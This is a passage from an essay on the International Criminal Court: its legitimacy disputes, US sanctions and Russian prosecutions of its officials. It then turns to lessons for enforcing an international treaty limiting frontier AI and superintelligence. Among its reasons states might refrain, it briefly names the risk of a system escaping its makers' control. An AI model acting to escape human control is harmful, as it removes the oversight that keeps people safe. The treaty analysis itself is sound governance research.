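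The choice of districts probably made opinion of the court look more favorable than it was nationally. Half of the respondents had witnessed the violence, probably a far larger share than in the country as a whole, and witnesses were less inclined to see bias. Kenya is also a member of the court, so the survey cannot show how people would react in a country that had refused to join.

Opinion of a court can also change quickly when leaders campaign against it. Dancy and colleagues report that close to 70% of Kenyans wanted the six main suspects tried in The Hague in mid-2010, but by mid-2013, after Kenyatta and Ruto's campaign, only 39% said they supported the court. The questions differed, so the size of the fall is approximate. OpenGlobalRights' *Why an anti-ICC narrative may help Kenyan leaders win votes* argues that the campaign helped Kenyatta win in 2013 and 2017. That may overstate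 its effect in 2013, when only 3% of about 6,000 voters in an exit poll named the ICC as the most important issue.

According to *Bridging the Legitimacy Divide*, the court struggles to answer such campaigns because citizens see their leaders as members of their own group, while the court is distant and needs extensive contact in person to make its case. The court did have one advantage in Kenya, where people distrusted their own judiciary. In an Afrobarometer survey, 66% of Kenyans thought it treated people unequally (Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke 2015, *Support for the International Criminal Court in Africa*).

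The American public has supported the court more than the US government has. In several surveys between 2002 and 2012, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked whether the United States should take part in the agreement on the ICC, and roughly seven in ten respondents usually said yes. The question described a court that would try people if their own country would not, without mentioning a warrant for an American general or an ally's prime minister. The surveys also predate the Afghanistan investigation and the warrants for Israelis.

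The political scientists Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin, whose work Dancy and colleagues discuss, argue that citizens who support their government react worse to an investigation if they expect it to target that government. If they are right, people in a non-member state could approve of the court for years and then turn against it when it charged one of their leaders.

### Which complaint cost the court more

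It is hard to tell how much legitimacy the court lost among African states by pursuing only weak states and how much by reaching non-members, because the dispute involved both. Bashir was president of Sudan, an African state that had not joined the court. The Security Council sent his case to the court, although three of the Council's five permanent members had never joined it either. African critics could object both that the court was judging only Africans and that governments exempt from it had chosen whom it would judge.

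Steinberg concludes that the later investigations of Americans, Russians and Israelis modestly reduced African complaints but provoked powerful non-members. The timing fits, but other changes may also have reduced African complaints. The cases against Kenyatta and Ruto collapsed in 2014 and 2016, which removed the grievance of the court's most active African opponents, and the members elected prosecutors whom African governments favoured.

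The court has probably lost more members by acting against powerful non-members than through its early focus on Africa. Two states left between 2009 and 2019, both while the prosecutor was examining their governments. Eight announced departures between April 2025 and November 2026, and at least four of them (Hungary, Chad, Naoero and Tajikistan) were siding with Israel, the United States or Russia, or responding to pressure from them. There is little sign that their citizens had stopped believing in the court. The court's ability to act against non-members has also attracted members. The last two states to join, Armenia in 2024 and Ukraine in 2025, had both been attacked by non-members.

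Each departure also reduces the territory where the court has jurisdiction over crimes by a non-member's nationals. In 2020 lawyers for Uyghur exiles asked the prosecutor to investigate Chinese officials, arguing that China had forced Uyghurs out of Tajikistan, much as Myanmar had driven the Rohingya into Bangladesh. The prosecutor found no basis to proceed on the evidence then available. Once Tajikistan's exit takes effect in November 2027, the court will lose this basis for jurisdiction over anything that happens there afterwards.

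## How the United States and Russia have retaliated against the court

Powerful non-members have encouraged members to leave the ICC and have also acted against the court themselves. Since the court opened in 2002, American governments have used legislation, cuts in aid and financial sanctions against it. Russia has prosecuted court officials.

### The 2002 law and the non-surrender agreements

In May 2002 President George W. Bush's administration told the UN that the United States did not intend to ratify the Rome Statute, which President Clinton had signed. That August Bush signed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act, which authorises the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans, and some allied personnel, held by the court or on its behalf. Critics called it the Hague Invasion Act because the court's cells are in the Netherlands, a NATO ally. The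 law remains in force, but no president has had to decide whether to use this power because the court has never held an American.

In June 2002 the United States also vetoed the renewal of the UN peacekeeping mission in Bosnia. Within two weeks the Security Council used its power to suspend cases under Article 16 of the Rome Statute and asked the court not to investigate peacekeepers from non-member states for a year. The Council renewed the request in 2003. In 2004, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States could not find enough votes for another renewal and dropped its proposal.

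Bilateral agreements offered wider protection. A government that signed one promised not to surrender Americans to the court without Washington's consent, and Article 98(2) gave such promises some legal effect. The 2002 law pressed governments to sign by cutting off military aid to members of the court that had not, except NATO members and some other close allies. In July 2003 Washington suspended military aid to 35 countries. By 2005 it had about 100 agreements, though some members, including Kenya, South Africa and Costa Rica, refused to sign.

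In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), the political scientist Judith Kelley used this campaign to study why governments keep treaty promises. Many members had joined the court before Washington asked them to weaken it, so their answers showed how they treated a commitment that had become harder to keep. Kelley found that governments were more likely to refuse the American request if they valued the court highly or had a strong rule of law at home. The second finding suggests that some refused partly because they had given their word. However, signing is an imperfect measure of disloyalty, because a government that never expected to arrest an American gave up little by promising not to.

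The aid cuts also damaged American ties with foreign armies, and Washington had lifted the cuts by 2008. Beth Van Schaack, a former American ambassador for criminal justice writing in the same 2026 collection as Dannenbaum, notes that many of the agreements remain in place. The United States went on to assist the court case by case, sharing information and helping to transfer fugitives.

### Sanctions on judges and prosecutors

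That help did not extend to cases against Americans. In March 2020 the court's appeals judges authorised an investigation that covered American forces in Afghanistan. Three months later, President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's staff, and in September his administration used it to sanction the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a senior official in her office. President Biden revoked the order in April 2021.

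Trump signed a new one, Executive Order 14203, on 6 February 2025. The list of targets has grown in stages.

| Date | Sanctioned by the United States | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The prosecutor, Karim Khan | Seeking warrants for Israeli leaders |
| June 2025 | Four judges | Authorising the Afghanistan investigation or the warrants for Israelis |
| July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories | Urging the court to prosecute Americans and Israelis |
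| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors | Rulings on Afghanistan, or support for the warrants for Israelis |
| September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights groups | Helping the court's case against Israelis |
| December 2025 | Two judges | Voting against an Israeli appeal |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer | The court's alleged abuses of power |
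| October 2026 | The court itself | Its claim to jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis |

By late August 2026 the list included nine of the court's 18 judges. Khan was on it too, although he had lost his post in July over allegations of sexual misconduct.

The earlier designations were tied to particular decisions. On 15 December 2025, appeals judges rejected an Israeli argument by three votes to two. Three days later, Rubio (2025), in *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel*, announced sanctions on two judges from the majority and cited their votes. One of the two dissenters, Judge Ibáñez Carranza, had been on the American sanctions list since June over the court's Afghanistan investigation. Judges in later cases could see which votes had led to sanctions.

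By August 2026 the U.S. complaint had widened to the whole court. When Rubio announced the sanctions on Akane in the State Department's *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026), he called the court corrupt and "fatally politicized."

### How sanctions can disable a court

When the Treasury puts someone on its sanctions list, Americans who hold any of that person's property must freeze and report it, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks such listings. The freeze alone might do little harm to a judge from Benin or Mongolia, who may own nothing in the United States. The ban on services does much more harm, because Americans who provide services to anyone on the list, or accept services from them, commit a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

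Foreign companies often comply too. A bank that loses access to the American financial system can no longer easily handle dollars, so for most banks it is safer to drop one customer. Three of the judges sued in June 2026, calling the sanctions "tantamount to the financial death penalty". According to Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*, they had lost banking services and credit cards, and in some cases health insurance.

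An institution depends on many more suppliers than an individual does. The court needs banks to receive its members' contributions and pay its staff, airlines and insurers so that investigators and witnesses can travel, and software to store evidence. Just Security's *Why the Trump Administration is Pushing States to Quit the ICC* warned in August 2026 that sanctions on the whole court could make it risky or impossible for many of these firms to work with it.

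After the United States sanctioned Khan in 2025, Microsoft reportedly cancelled his email account to avoid liability. Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court, but the court began moving to a European provider. European governments also stepped up their search for alternatives to American software.

American judges have limited the sanctions, mostly to protect Americans. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled for two law professors who advised the court, finding that the order restricted their speech in a way the government could not justify. The ruling protects only those two. In a case brought by Albanese's family, appeals judges in Washington suggested that foreigners working abroad may not have the same free-speech right, which could defeat the ICC judges' own suit. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) describes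 a broader suit that it and three other organisations filed on 11 August to have the sanctions struck down altogether.

Member states could also use blocking statutes, which exist in some legal systems and forbid firms to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The August essay on the withdrawal campaign urged governments to use them but conceded that they would not fully solve the problem. A European bank under such a law would have to weigh a penalty at home against the loss of its dollar business, which would usually be the greater threat.

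### The campaign to dismantle the court

On 13 July 2026, Rubio promised to take the court apart "brick by brick, if necessary". The United States has no legal power to do that, since only member states can dissolve the court, as JURIST points out. The State Department's stated aim was instead to "systematically disable" the court's ability to operate, according to its announcement, reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *State Department Launches Campaign to Dismantle International Criminal Court’s Threat* (2026).

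The department announced that American diplomats would urge members to withdraw and ask other non-members to put pressure on their own partners. States that relied on American assistance but would not reject the court's authority over Americans would face "increased scrutiny". It also listed visa bans and further sanctions. The announcement did not mention the warrants for Israelis, but Trump told a cabinet meeting that month that the campaign was about "trying to defend Bibi [Netanyahu] and various other people".

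Withdrawals would weaken the court slowly, if at all, since each requires a year's notice. Ten members pay about 70% of the budget, and the three largest contributors, Japan, Germany and France, still support the court. Since the United States could impose sanctions alone, Just Security suggests that Rubio's real aim in recruiting other governments was political cover. This is an inference about motive, but it fits the timing, since the heaviest sanctions came three months after the appeal for allies.

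In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that countries should leave the court immediately. Arab News' *Only Naoero heeds Trump's call to abandon ICC* (2026) reports that only Naoero, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, heeded the call. Chad had already announced its exit before the speech. Naoero's departure would reduce the court's funding and territory very little, and other governments defended the court at the same meeting.

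On 9 October the Treasury added the court itself to its sanctions list. Rubio said the United States was "cutting off their resources and crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The listing took effect immediately, but the Treasury also issued four general licences, which are blanket permissions for dealings that would otherwise be illegal. They cover transactions with the court, telecommunications and business software, staff pensions, and detainees, according to Mr. Sanctions.

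The most important licence lets the court continue its basic operations for 180 days, until 7 April 2027, so most reports give that date as the start of the sanctions. The State Department said the delay would give member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns.

### The American demands

The United States wants the court to have jurisdiction only over nationals of its member states, wherever the crime took place. Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026), citing Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, reports that the United States also demands immunity for heads of state and an end to the investigation in the Palestinian territories.

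The first demand would remove the delegation argument from the court's law. Ukraine, for example, could still ask the court to try Ukrainians but not Russians. Depending on the wording, the Security Council might still be able to refer such cases to the court, but Russia could veto a referral. Mark Kersten argues in his *Justice in Conflict* essay that the warrant for Putin would "evaporate" and that Min Aung Hlaing of Myanmar would also escape. Whether existing warrants lapsed would depend on whether the change applied to past crimes.

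In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin all called for the court to lose its jurisdiction over sitting heads of state, according to The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). This would be a narrower change than the first demand. Russian generals could still face trial over Ukraine, and so could Putin after he left office unless the court's members also granted immunity to former leaders.

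Members could not meet these demands in full by April even if they all wanted to. An amendment to the court's jurisdiction takes effect one year after seven-eighths of the members ratify it, which currently means 110 of 125 states. Members also cannot close the Palestine investigation, because the Rome Statute makes the prosecutor and judges independent of the governments that elect them. The American phrase "meaningful progress" allows for less than full compliance, but only the US government will decide what counts.

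### The members' answer

The Assembly of States Parties normally meets in New York in years when it elects judges, but because of the sanctions on Akane and other officials, it met in The Hague from 30 November to 7 December 2026. According to the ICC, the Assembly's Bureau had already called on the United States to revoke the October sanctions immediately.

On the last day the members unanimously adopted a resolution setting up a contact group of up to 11 states, including the Netherlands. Its most urgent task is to get "measures which are threatening the functioning of the court" lifted. The group will report to the court every month and cannot take decisions for the other members. *国际刑事法院将与美谈判，力争解除制裁*, a Kyodo report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), gives 21 December as the target date for choosing the group's members. There are to be one or two from each region, and Japan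 is expected to join.

The Assembly did not adopt the American demands. Its resolution supported the Rome Statute, which allows sitting heads of state to be prosecuted. It also expressed deep concern about reprisals against the court's staff, but did not name the United States. Kyra Wigard, a law professor at Utrecht University, said that nothing in the text allows the contact group to agree to drop an investigation or rewrite the statute.

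Members could agree unanimously more easily because the resolution settled so little. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) had reported that diplomats thought members were unlikely to agree on what reforms to offer. In private, several of the diplomats said that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states "could be clarified". Such a clarification might not bind the judges, who interpret the statute themselves, but it would show every government considering an arrest that members' support for the 2019 ruling on Bashir had weakened.

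### The Afghanistan investigation

The American part of the Afghanistan investigation was first refused, then approved, then neglected and finally closed. In November 2017, Bensouda asked for permission to investigate the Taliban, Afghan government forces, American troops and the CIA. The CIA had held some prisoners at secret sites in Poland, Romania and Lithuania, all members of the court.

In April 2019 three judges refused to authorise an investigation. They agreed there was reason to believe crimes had been committed, but concluded that an investigation would not serve "the interests of justice" because so much time had passed and the governments concerned were unlikely to cooperate. The United States had revoked Bensouda's visa a week earlier, and Trump hailed the ruling as a victory. Despite American threats, the appeals judges overturned the ruling in March 2020, holding that the lower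 judges should not have considered the interests of justice. The United States later imposed sanctions.

The investigation made little progress even then. Afghanistan's government asked the court to let it handle the cases itself, which put the prosecutor's work on hold. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and the next month Khan, Bensouda's successor, asked to resume the investigation with a focus on the Taliban and the Afghan branch of Islamic State. He gave the alleged American crimes lower priority, citing limited resources and, according to ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026), the difficulty of getting evidence.

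In 2026 judges ordered prosecutors to split the Afghanistan investigation in two, with one part covering the Taliban's conduct since 2021 and the other covering the original allegations, including those against Americans. On 12 November the judges closed the second part. They cited "significant limitations" on the prosecution's ability to investigate and secure evidence, but did not elaborate in the public filing. The Express Tribune's *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026) reports that the judges believed prosecutors had not shown they could investigate effectively beyond the Taliban case. The prosecutor's office has appealed. Warrants for four Taliban leaders remain in effect.

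The decision came five weeks after the United States sanctioned the court, and some observers connected the two. *The ICC Closes Its Case on US Torture in Afghanistan* (Costa, 2026) described the closure in its headline as coming after pressure from Trump. It is reasonable to suspect that this pressure played a part. In July the State Department had complained that the court refused to close these cases, and by November it was openly waiting for signs of progress. Judges who feared for the court's survival had a motive to end a stalled investigation.

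Other facts fit the judges' explanation better. The allegations against Americans had been dormant for five years, and the judges also closed the inquiry into Islamic State, which the United States had no reason to protect. Prosecutors have appealed even though both deputy prosecutors are under sanctions. Nema Milaninia, a former ICC lawyer who wrote alongside Dannenbaum, notes that Khan shelved the allegations against Americans after the first round of sanctions had been lifted.

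The public record does not establish why the judges closed the case. The appeal may not either, because a ruling on whether the decision was lawful need not reveal the judges' motives. The United States may have protected its personnel mainly by withholding cooperation. If investigators could not obtain its records or question its officers, it did not need to frighten any judge. In 2026 the judges cited a lack of evidence, which is close to what their colleagues had predicted in 2019.

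The closure has not satisfied Washington so far. It leaves the statute unchanged, and the April deadline stands.

### Russia's criminal cases

Russia signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but withdrew its signature in November 2016, after the prosecutor's office described Crimea as occupied territory. In 2022 Dutch intelligence announced that it had stopped a Russian military spy from starting an internship at the court under a false Brazilian identity.

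Russia began retaliating openly within days of the March 2023 warrant for Putin. Investigators opened a criminal case against Khan and the judges involved, accusing them of prosecuting people they knew to be innocent. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, suggested that a hypersonic missile could hit the court's building. In April Russia made it a crime to help carry out decisions against Russia by international bodies it does not belong to.

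In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted Khan and eight current and former ICC judges, including Akane, in their absence. It sentenced Khan to 15 years in prison and the judges to between three and a half and 15 years. None of them is in Russian custody. When the United States sanctioned Akane, Russia was the only other country to have done so (Shelton, 2026, *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer*).

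The convictions make travel dangerous for these officials in Russia and in any country that might hand them over. The convictions do little to stop the court from working, because it does not depend on Russian banks or software and its members have no duty to enforce a Russian verdict. Russia has more influence over members that depend on it for fuel or income, such as Mongolia and Tajikistan, than over the court itself.

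### The warrants and the April deadline

Neither country has got the court to withdraw a warrant. The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant remain in force after almost two years of American sanctions on officials, as do those for Putin and five other Russians after the Moscow trial. The appeals judges ruled against Israel in December 2025, when several of the court's judges were already under sanctions. This is good evidence that personal sanctions did not determine the outcome of the most contested case. They may still have had effects that outsiders cannot detect, such as prosecutors delaying or abandoning requests for other warrants, or qualified lawyers deciding not to work for the court.

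The campaign to get members to leave the court has also had little effect. A few are leaving, some for their own reasons, but none of the court's main funders is among them.

Sanctions on the whole court could do more damage than either effort, because they don't depend on persuading judges or members. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, described the court as in "survival mode" when the Assembly opened. If the main licence expires on 7 April and banks and software firms stop serving the court, it could be unable to pay staff or hold trials, even if it kept all its members and warrants and its 18 judges still had the legal authority to try Putin or Netanyahu.

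## Where AI enforcement resembles the court's work and where it differs

In February 2025 Pearce recommended studying the court as a model for an AI treaty because AI rules, like the court's, would have to bind people and not only governments. It may seem an unlikely model, since the United States can cut the court off from its banks.

### Pearce's argument

Many proposals for an AI treaty are modeled on arms control, in which international inspectors check what governments have built. But private companies do most of the leading AI work, so a global limit on the computing power used for training would have to bind corporations and individual researchers. Pearce calls the ICC the leading example of a treaty body that enforces rules against persons other than states, and argues that AI negotiators could reuse parts of its design.

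Just as the court defers to national prosecutors, an AI treaty could let each member police its own laboratories, with an international body as the fallback. This would save negotiators from inventing a system of jurisdiction. Pearce also recommends the cooperation duties in Part 9 of the Rome Statute. A breach might involve a data centre in one country, engineers in another and a company registered in a third, and investigators would need evidence from all three countries. Negotiators could also learn from the court's disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy.

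Pearce wants international oversight mainly because of the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", which lets a company profit in one country from AI it developed unlawfully in another. Regulators can inspect laboratories in their own countries, but it is unreasonable to expect each of them to review a company's conduct everywhere it operates.

Members can already close part of this loophole. A company that sells a forbidden model's services in a member state is acting on that state's territory, so the state can fine it or shut it out without relying on the delegation argument. But finding out how the company trained the model abroad is hard. Closing the loophole also would not affect a government that builds a system for its own army and sells nothing.

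Pearce acknowledges that the ICC tries only individuals, while AI rules would mostly target companies. Pearce also grants that the crimes the court tries may reasonably seem far more heinous than a developer's breach of a technical limit, and that governments are unlikely to let an international criminal court rule on AI development. Pearce therefore favours penalties closer to the EU's fines. The article also assumes that enough governments already support a treaty. National enforcement and cooperation duties work only where a government has accepted them, and Italy and Hungary disregarded their duties to cooperate even as members of the court.

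### The pessimistic inference

The court's record invites a bleak conclusion about AI:

1. The ICC has almost never obtained custody of officials whose non-member government wanted to protect them.
2. Enforcing AI rules against a holdout is like the court's task in the respects that matter.
3. Therefore, members of an AI agreement will rarely succeed in enforcing its rules against holdouts.

The record of arrests supports the first claim. The claim that the two tasks are alike is much shakier.

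The court can wait years for an arrest, but members of an AI agreement would have to stop a forbidden system before it existed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. It also estimates that if the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

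Construction is also quick. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. A holdout could build the data centre and train a model in less time than the almost 22 months that El Hishri, the Libyan prison official, will have waited between his arrest and the opening of his trial.

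The court fails unless some government hands over the suspect, but an AI agreement could succeed without any arrests, as long as a banned project lacked chips, electricity or engineers. Russia needed nothing from the court's members to deport Ukrainian children, whereas nearly any state that wanted to build advanced AI would need hardware from a handful of foreign firms.

An AI programme would also need researchers who are scarce. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and report a common belief that only a few hundred are critical. In 2025 David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to develop a frontier model. An AI programme might struggle to replace 50 of these researchers, whereas an army can replace a general who is afraid to travel. Companies are easier targets than people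 in some ways, because they have bank accounts, customers and suppliers abroad.

The comparison is less encouraging on territory, which matters to both tasks. The Rohingya ruling suggests that members' courts probably could not try anyone for a model that a non-member state trained entirely on its own territory. Many projects would span several countries, though. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. Their draft would therefore bar members from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or equipping prohibited research, so that each member involved would have to stop its part.

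### Detecting a forbidden project

People usually find out that an army is bombing power stations without the help of inspectors, but forbidden AI training leaves no bodies and few witnesses, so members would have to look for it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a superintelligence project would be extremely hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a more determined opponent, a government willing to spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors.

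How visible a breach is depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit several existing models exceeded. Their draft puts the speed of one H100, a widely used AI chip, at 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of these chips would need four years to reach the limit, but 1,000 would need just over three weeks. Those 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million at the draft's 2025 prices and would fit in an ordinary building.

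Crossing this limit would not produce superintelligence, because the limit includes a wide safety margin. But satellites might miss breaches of such a low limit. A higher one would be easier to police but would leave less margin. The problem also grows with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so a task that took 27,000 chips would take 1,000 three years later. That is their main reason for restricting research as well as hardware. Research is harder to monitor, though, and they admit that work on new kinds of AI might involve only a few people and common equipment.

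The draft relies on intelligence agencies to find such projects, and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum. It would also allow inspections at 24 hours' notice, but a holdout would have no duty to admit the inspectors.

### Deterring an engineer and a president

Punishment deters someone when its likelihood times its severity exceeds their expected gain, and this calculation differs between an engineer and a head of government. The numbers below are invented.

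Suppose an engineer values a job at a holdout's laboratory at 20 and would count a prison sentence as a loss of 100. If the engineer expects to keep visiting family in member states, the chance of arrest might be 30%. The expected loss of 30 exceeds the gain, so the engineer turns the job down. If the engineer is willing never to leave the holdout, the chance might fall to 2% and the expected loss to 2. Being confined to one country is also a loss, say 15, which brings the total to 17, so the job is still just worth taking.

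Members could deter the engineer without arresting anyone, by offering safe and well-paid work at home. If that cut the gain from moving abroad to 12, the total loss of 17 would outweigh it. Governments did something similar in 1994, when they founded the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

Now suppose a head of government thinks superintelligence would make the country militarily supreme and values that at 1,000. The loss from a trial would still be 100, a tenth of the gain, so even the certainty of a trial would not deter the leader. The chance of a trial would also be lowest if the project succeeded, because nobody could easily arrest the leader of a country with overwhelming power. A leader who expected only modestly better weapons, worth 50, would be deterred by a chance of trial above 50%, but the ICC has never come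 close to that with a serving leader.

Criminal penalties would therefore be more useful against a project's staff than against the government behind it. A project that needed 150 engineers would slow down if 100 of them refused to join, even if the president wasn't deterred.

### Pursuing superintelligence as a crime

The strongest proposal for criminal penalties is in a footnote to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The footnote suggests that governments explore extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". Scher and colleagues repeat the suggestion. *A Tentative Draft* says its drafters are not well versed in international law, and neither text develops the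 idea further.

Treating reckless AI training as a crime against humanity would require a new definition of the crime. Under the Rome Statute, crimes against humanity must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and training a model, even recklessly, is not such an attack. Existing law on AI starts from harm that someone has carried out. For example, *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* (2026) considers an intelligence officer who oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, which the government then uses to detain them. The legal question is whether the officer took part in the persecution, and building the system matters only as a contribution to it.

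Intent is an even bigger obstacle. Most people who try to build superintelligence believe it will benefit humanity, so prosecutors could seldom prove that they meant to act at humanity's expense. Another part of the website's draft counts any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. That may be a sensible rule between governments, but the Rome Statute forbids shifting the burden of proof onto a defendant.

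*International criminal law and the future of humanity* argues for a crime of "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, separate from genocide and crimes against humanity. It would cover a group that wanted everyone dead, but not a company that accepted a 10% risk of disaster in pursuit of profit.

Adding an AI crime to the Rome Statute would not necessarily let the court prosecute nationals of states that never joined, either. Under Article 121(5), the court cannot apply a new crime to nationals of a member that has not accepted the amendment. When members added several war crimes in 2010, they agreed that nationals of non-members would have the same protection. If they followed that precedent for an AI crime, nationals of non-members would be exempt even though the crime was meant to cover them.

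National criminal law is a more practical route. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would impose up to 20 years in prison on people who violate a ban on superintelligence and a "corporate death penalty" on companies, which, according to MeriTalk, means forcing them to dissolve. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law.

National legislators need not require proof of intent to harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), for example, proposes strict liability for developers who create systemic risks. The banned systems would still be hard to define. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would ban traits its sponsors say existing AI already has. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of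 tasks, not only those that far exceed it.

A state can also apply its criminal law to its own citizens abroad. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would prohibit Americans from advancing AI capabilities inside China. An AI agreement could require every member to pass similar laws, so that researchers could not escape the rules by moving to a state that hasn't joined. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants such researchers to know that they risk arrest. That state would probably refuse to extradite them, though, since extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

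### Trust between states that fear the same disaster

Katzke and Futerman argue that a government that understood superintelligence would have its own reasons not to build it. Racing could provoke a rival to attack, the system might escape its makers' control, and even a controllable system could let a few people seize power at home. The pessimistic inference instead assumes that a holdout is a lawbreaker that others must restrain.

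They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, from one state's point of view, are these:

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state builds | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine, about 11%. The state therefore doesn't need to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back, and imperfect inspections could be enough to prevent a race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement between rational states would probably need little enforcement.

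The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 2, building would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The paper assumes that states put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. It does not defend these assumptions, because the argument it criticizes, that the United States should race to build superintelligence, already relies on them.

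A government that shares these beliefs and fears catastrophe may still build superintelligence. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. The United States builds because 10% is the smaller risk. If inspections convinced it that the chance of China building was below 10%, it would hold back.

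Trust gets harder as more states are involved. If ten states could each build superintelligence, and each independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back would be about 60%. The argument is therefore more convincing for two great powers than for all the states a treaty would have to cover.

Those two powers probably do not share the necessary beliefs. In September 2026 their governments agreed to hold talks that *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name suggests more common ground than there was. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese statement called the talks an "AI Dialogue".

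*Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reported before the September summit that worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. But Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while the two governments discussed them, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). When Trump and Xi agreed in November to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, the United States was also tightening a ban on Chinese companies, according to Udinmwen.

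Finke assumes that governments negotiating an AI limit would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher, and governments later accepted inspections of their nuclear facilities that they might otherwise have thought intrusive. Finke supports the assumption partly with a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI figures from both countries, but a president may not agree with those experts. Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt.

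### A small state that hosts a data centre

Suppose the United States and China have both joined an AI agreement, but a small island state with cheap electricity has not. An American company leases land there and builds a data centre for AI training that the agreement forbids.

The project depends on members for almost everything, including its chips, its money, most of its engineers and, eventually, its customers. The United States could prosecute the company and its American staff under its own laws, and other members could refuse to let it sell the model's services. The company might move its headquarters to the island and its managers might take local citizenship, but they would still need suppliers and somewhere to sell. Members could largely close this loophole, which Pearce describes, with powers they already have.

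The host government has little at stake beyond rent, tax and jobs, so members could probably outbid the company. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests offering poorer countries technical help, a subsidy for monitoring and access to members' supervised computing. The greatest danger is delay, because a data centre that takes four months to build could be running before members had agreed on an offer. The island would also be harder to persuade if it depended on another state that had not joined, as Mongolia depends on Russia.

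### A middle power that buys chips

A richer state with its own engineers might buy thousands of AI chips before the agreement takes effect, refuse to join and then start a government project. Prosecuting its officials would probably achieve little because, much like Russia's generals, they would have a government to protect them and no need to visit member states, and their conduct would be legal at home.

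The state is in a weaker physical position than Russia. It can't easily replace its chips, which wear out and become obsolete, and foreign intelligence agencies could probably find a large facility. Members would still have to move quickly. Finke treats a lagging non-member that obtains enough chips and starts building as the typical emergency, and recommends letting members leave the agreement at four months' notice so they can stay ahead. This protects members from being overtaken, but it restarts the race.

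Under the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues, members may keep using their AI chips for permitted purposes under supervision, a benefit the ICC cannot offer. A middle power that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and industry could get most of what it wants by joining. One that fears a nuclear-armed neighbour might not be satisfied unless the neighbour joined too. If such a state refused every offer, members would be left with trade restrictions or, at the extreme, sabotage or military action.

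### The United States or China outside the agreement

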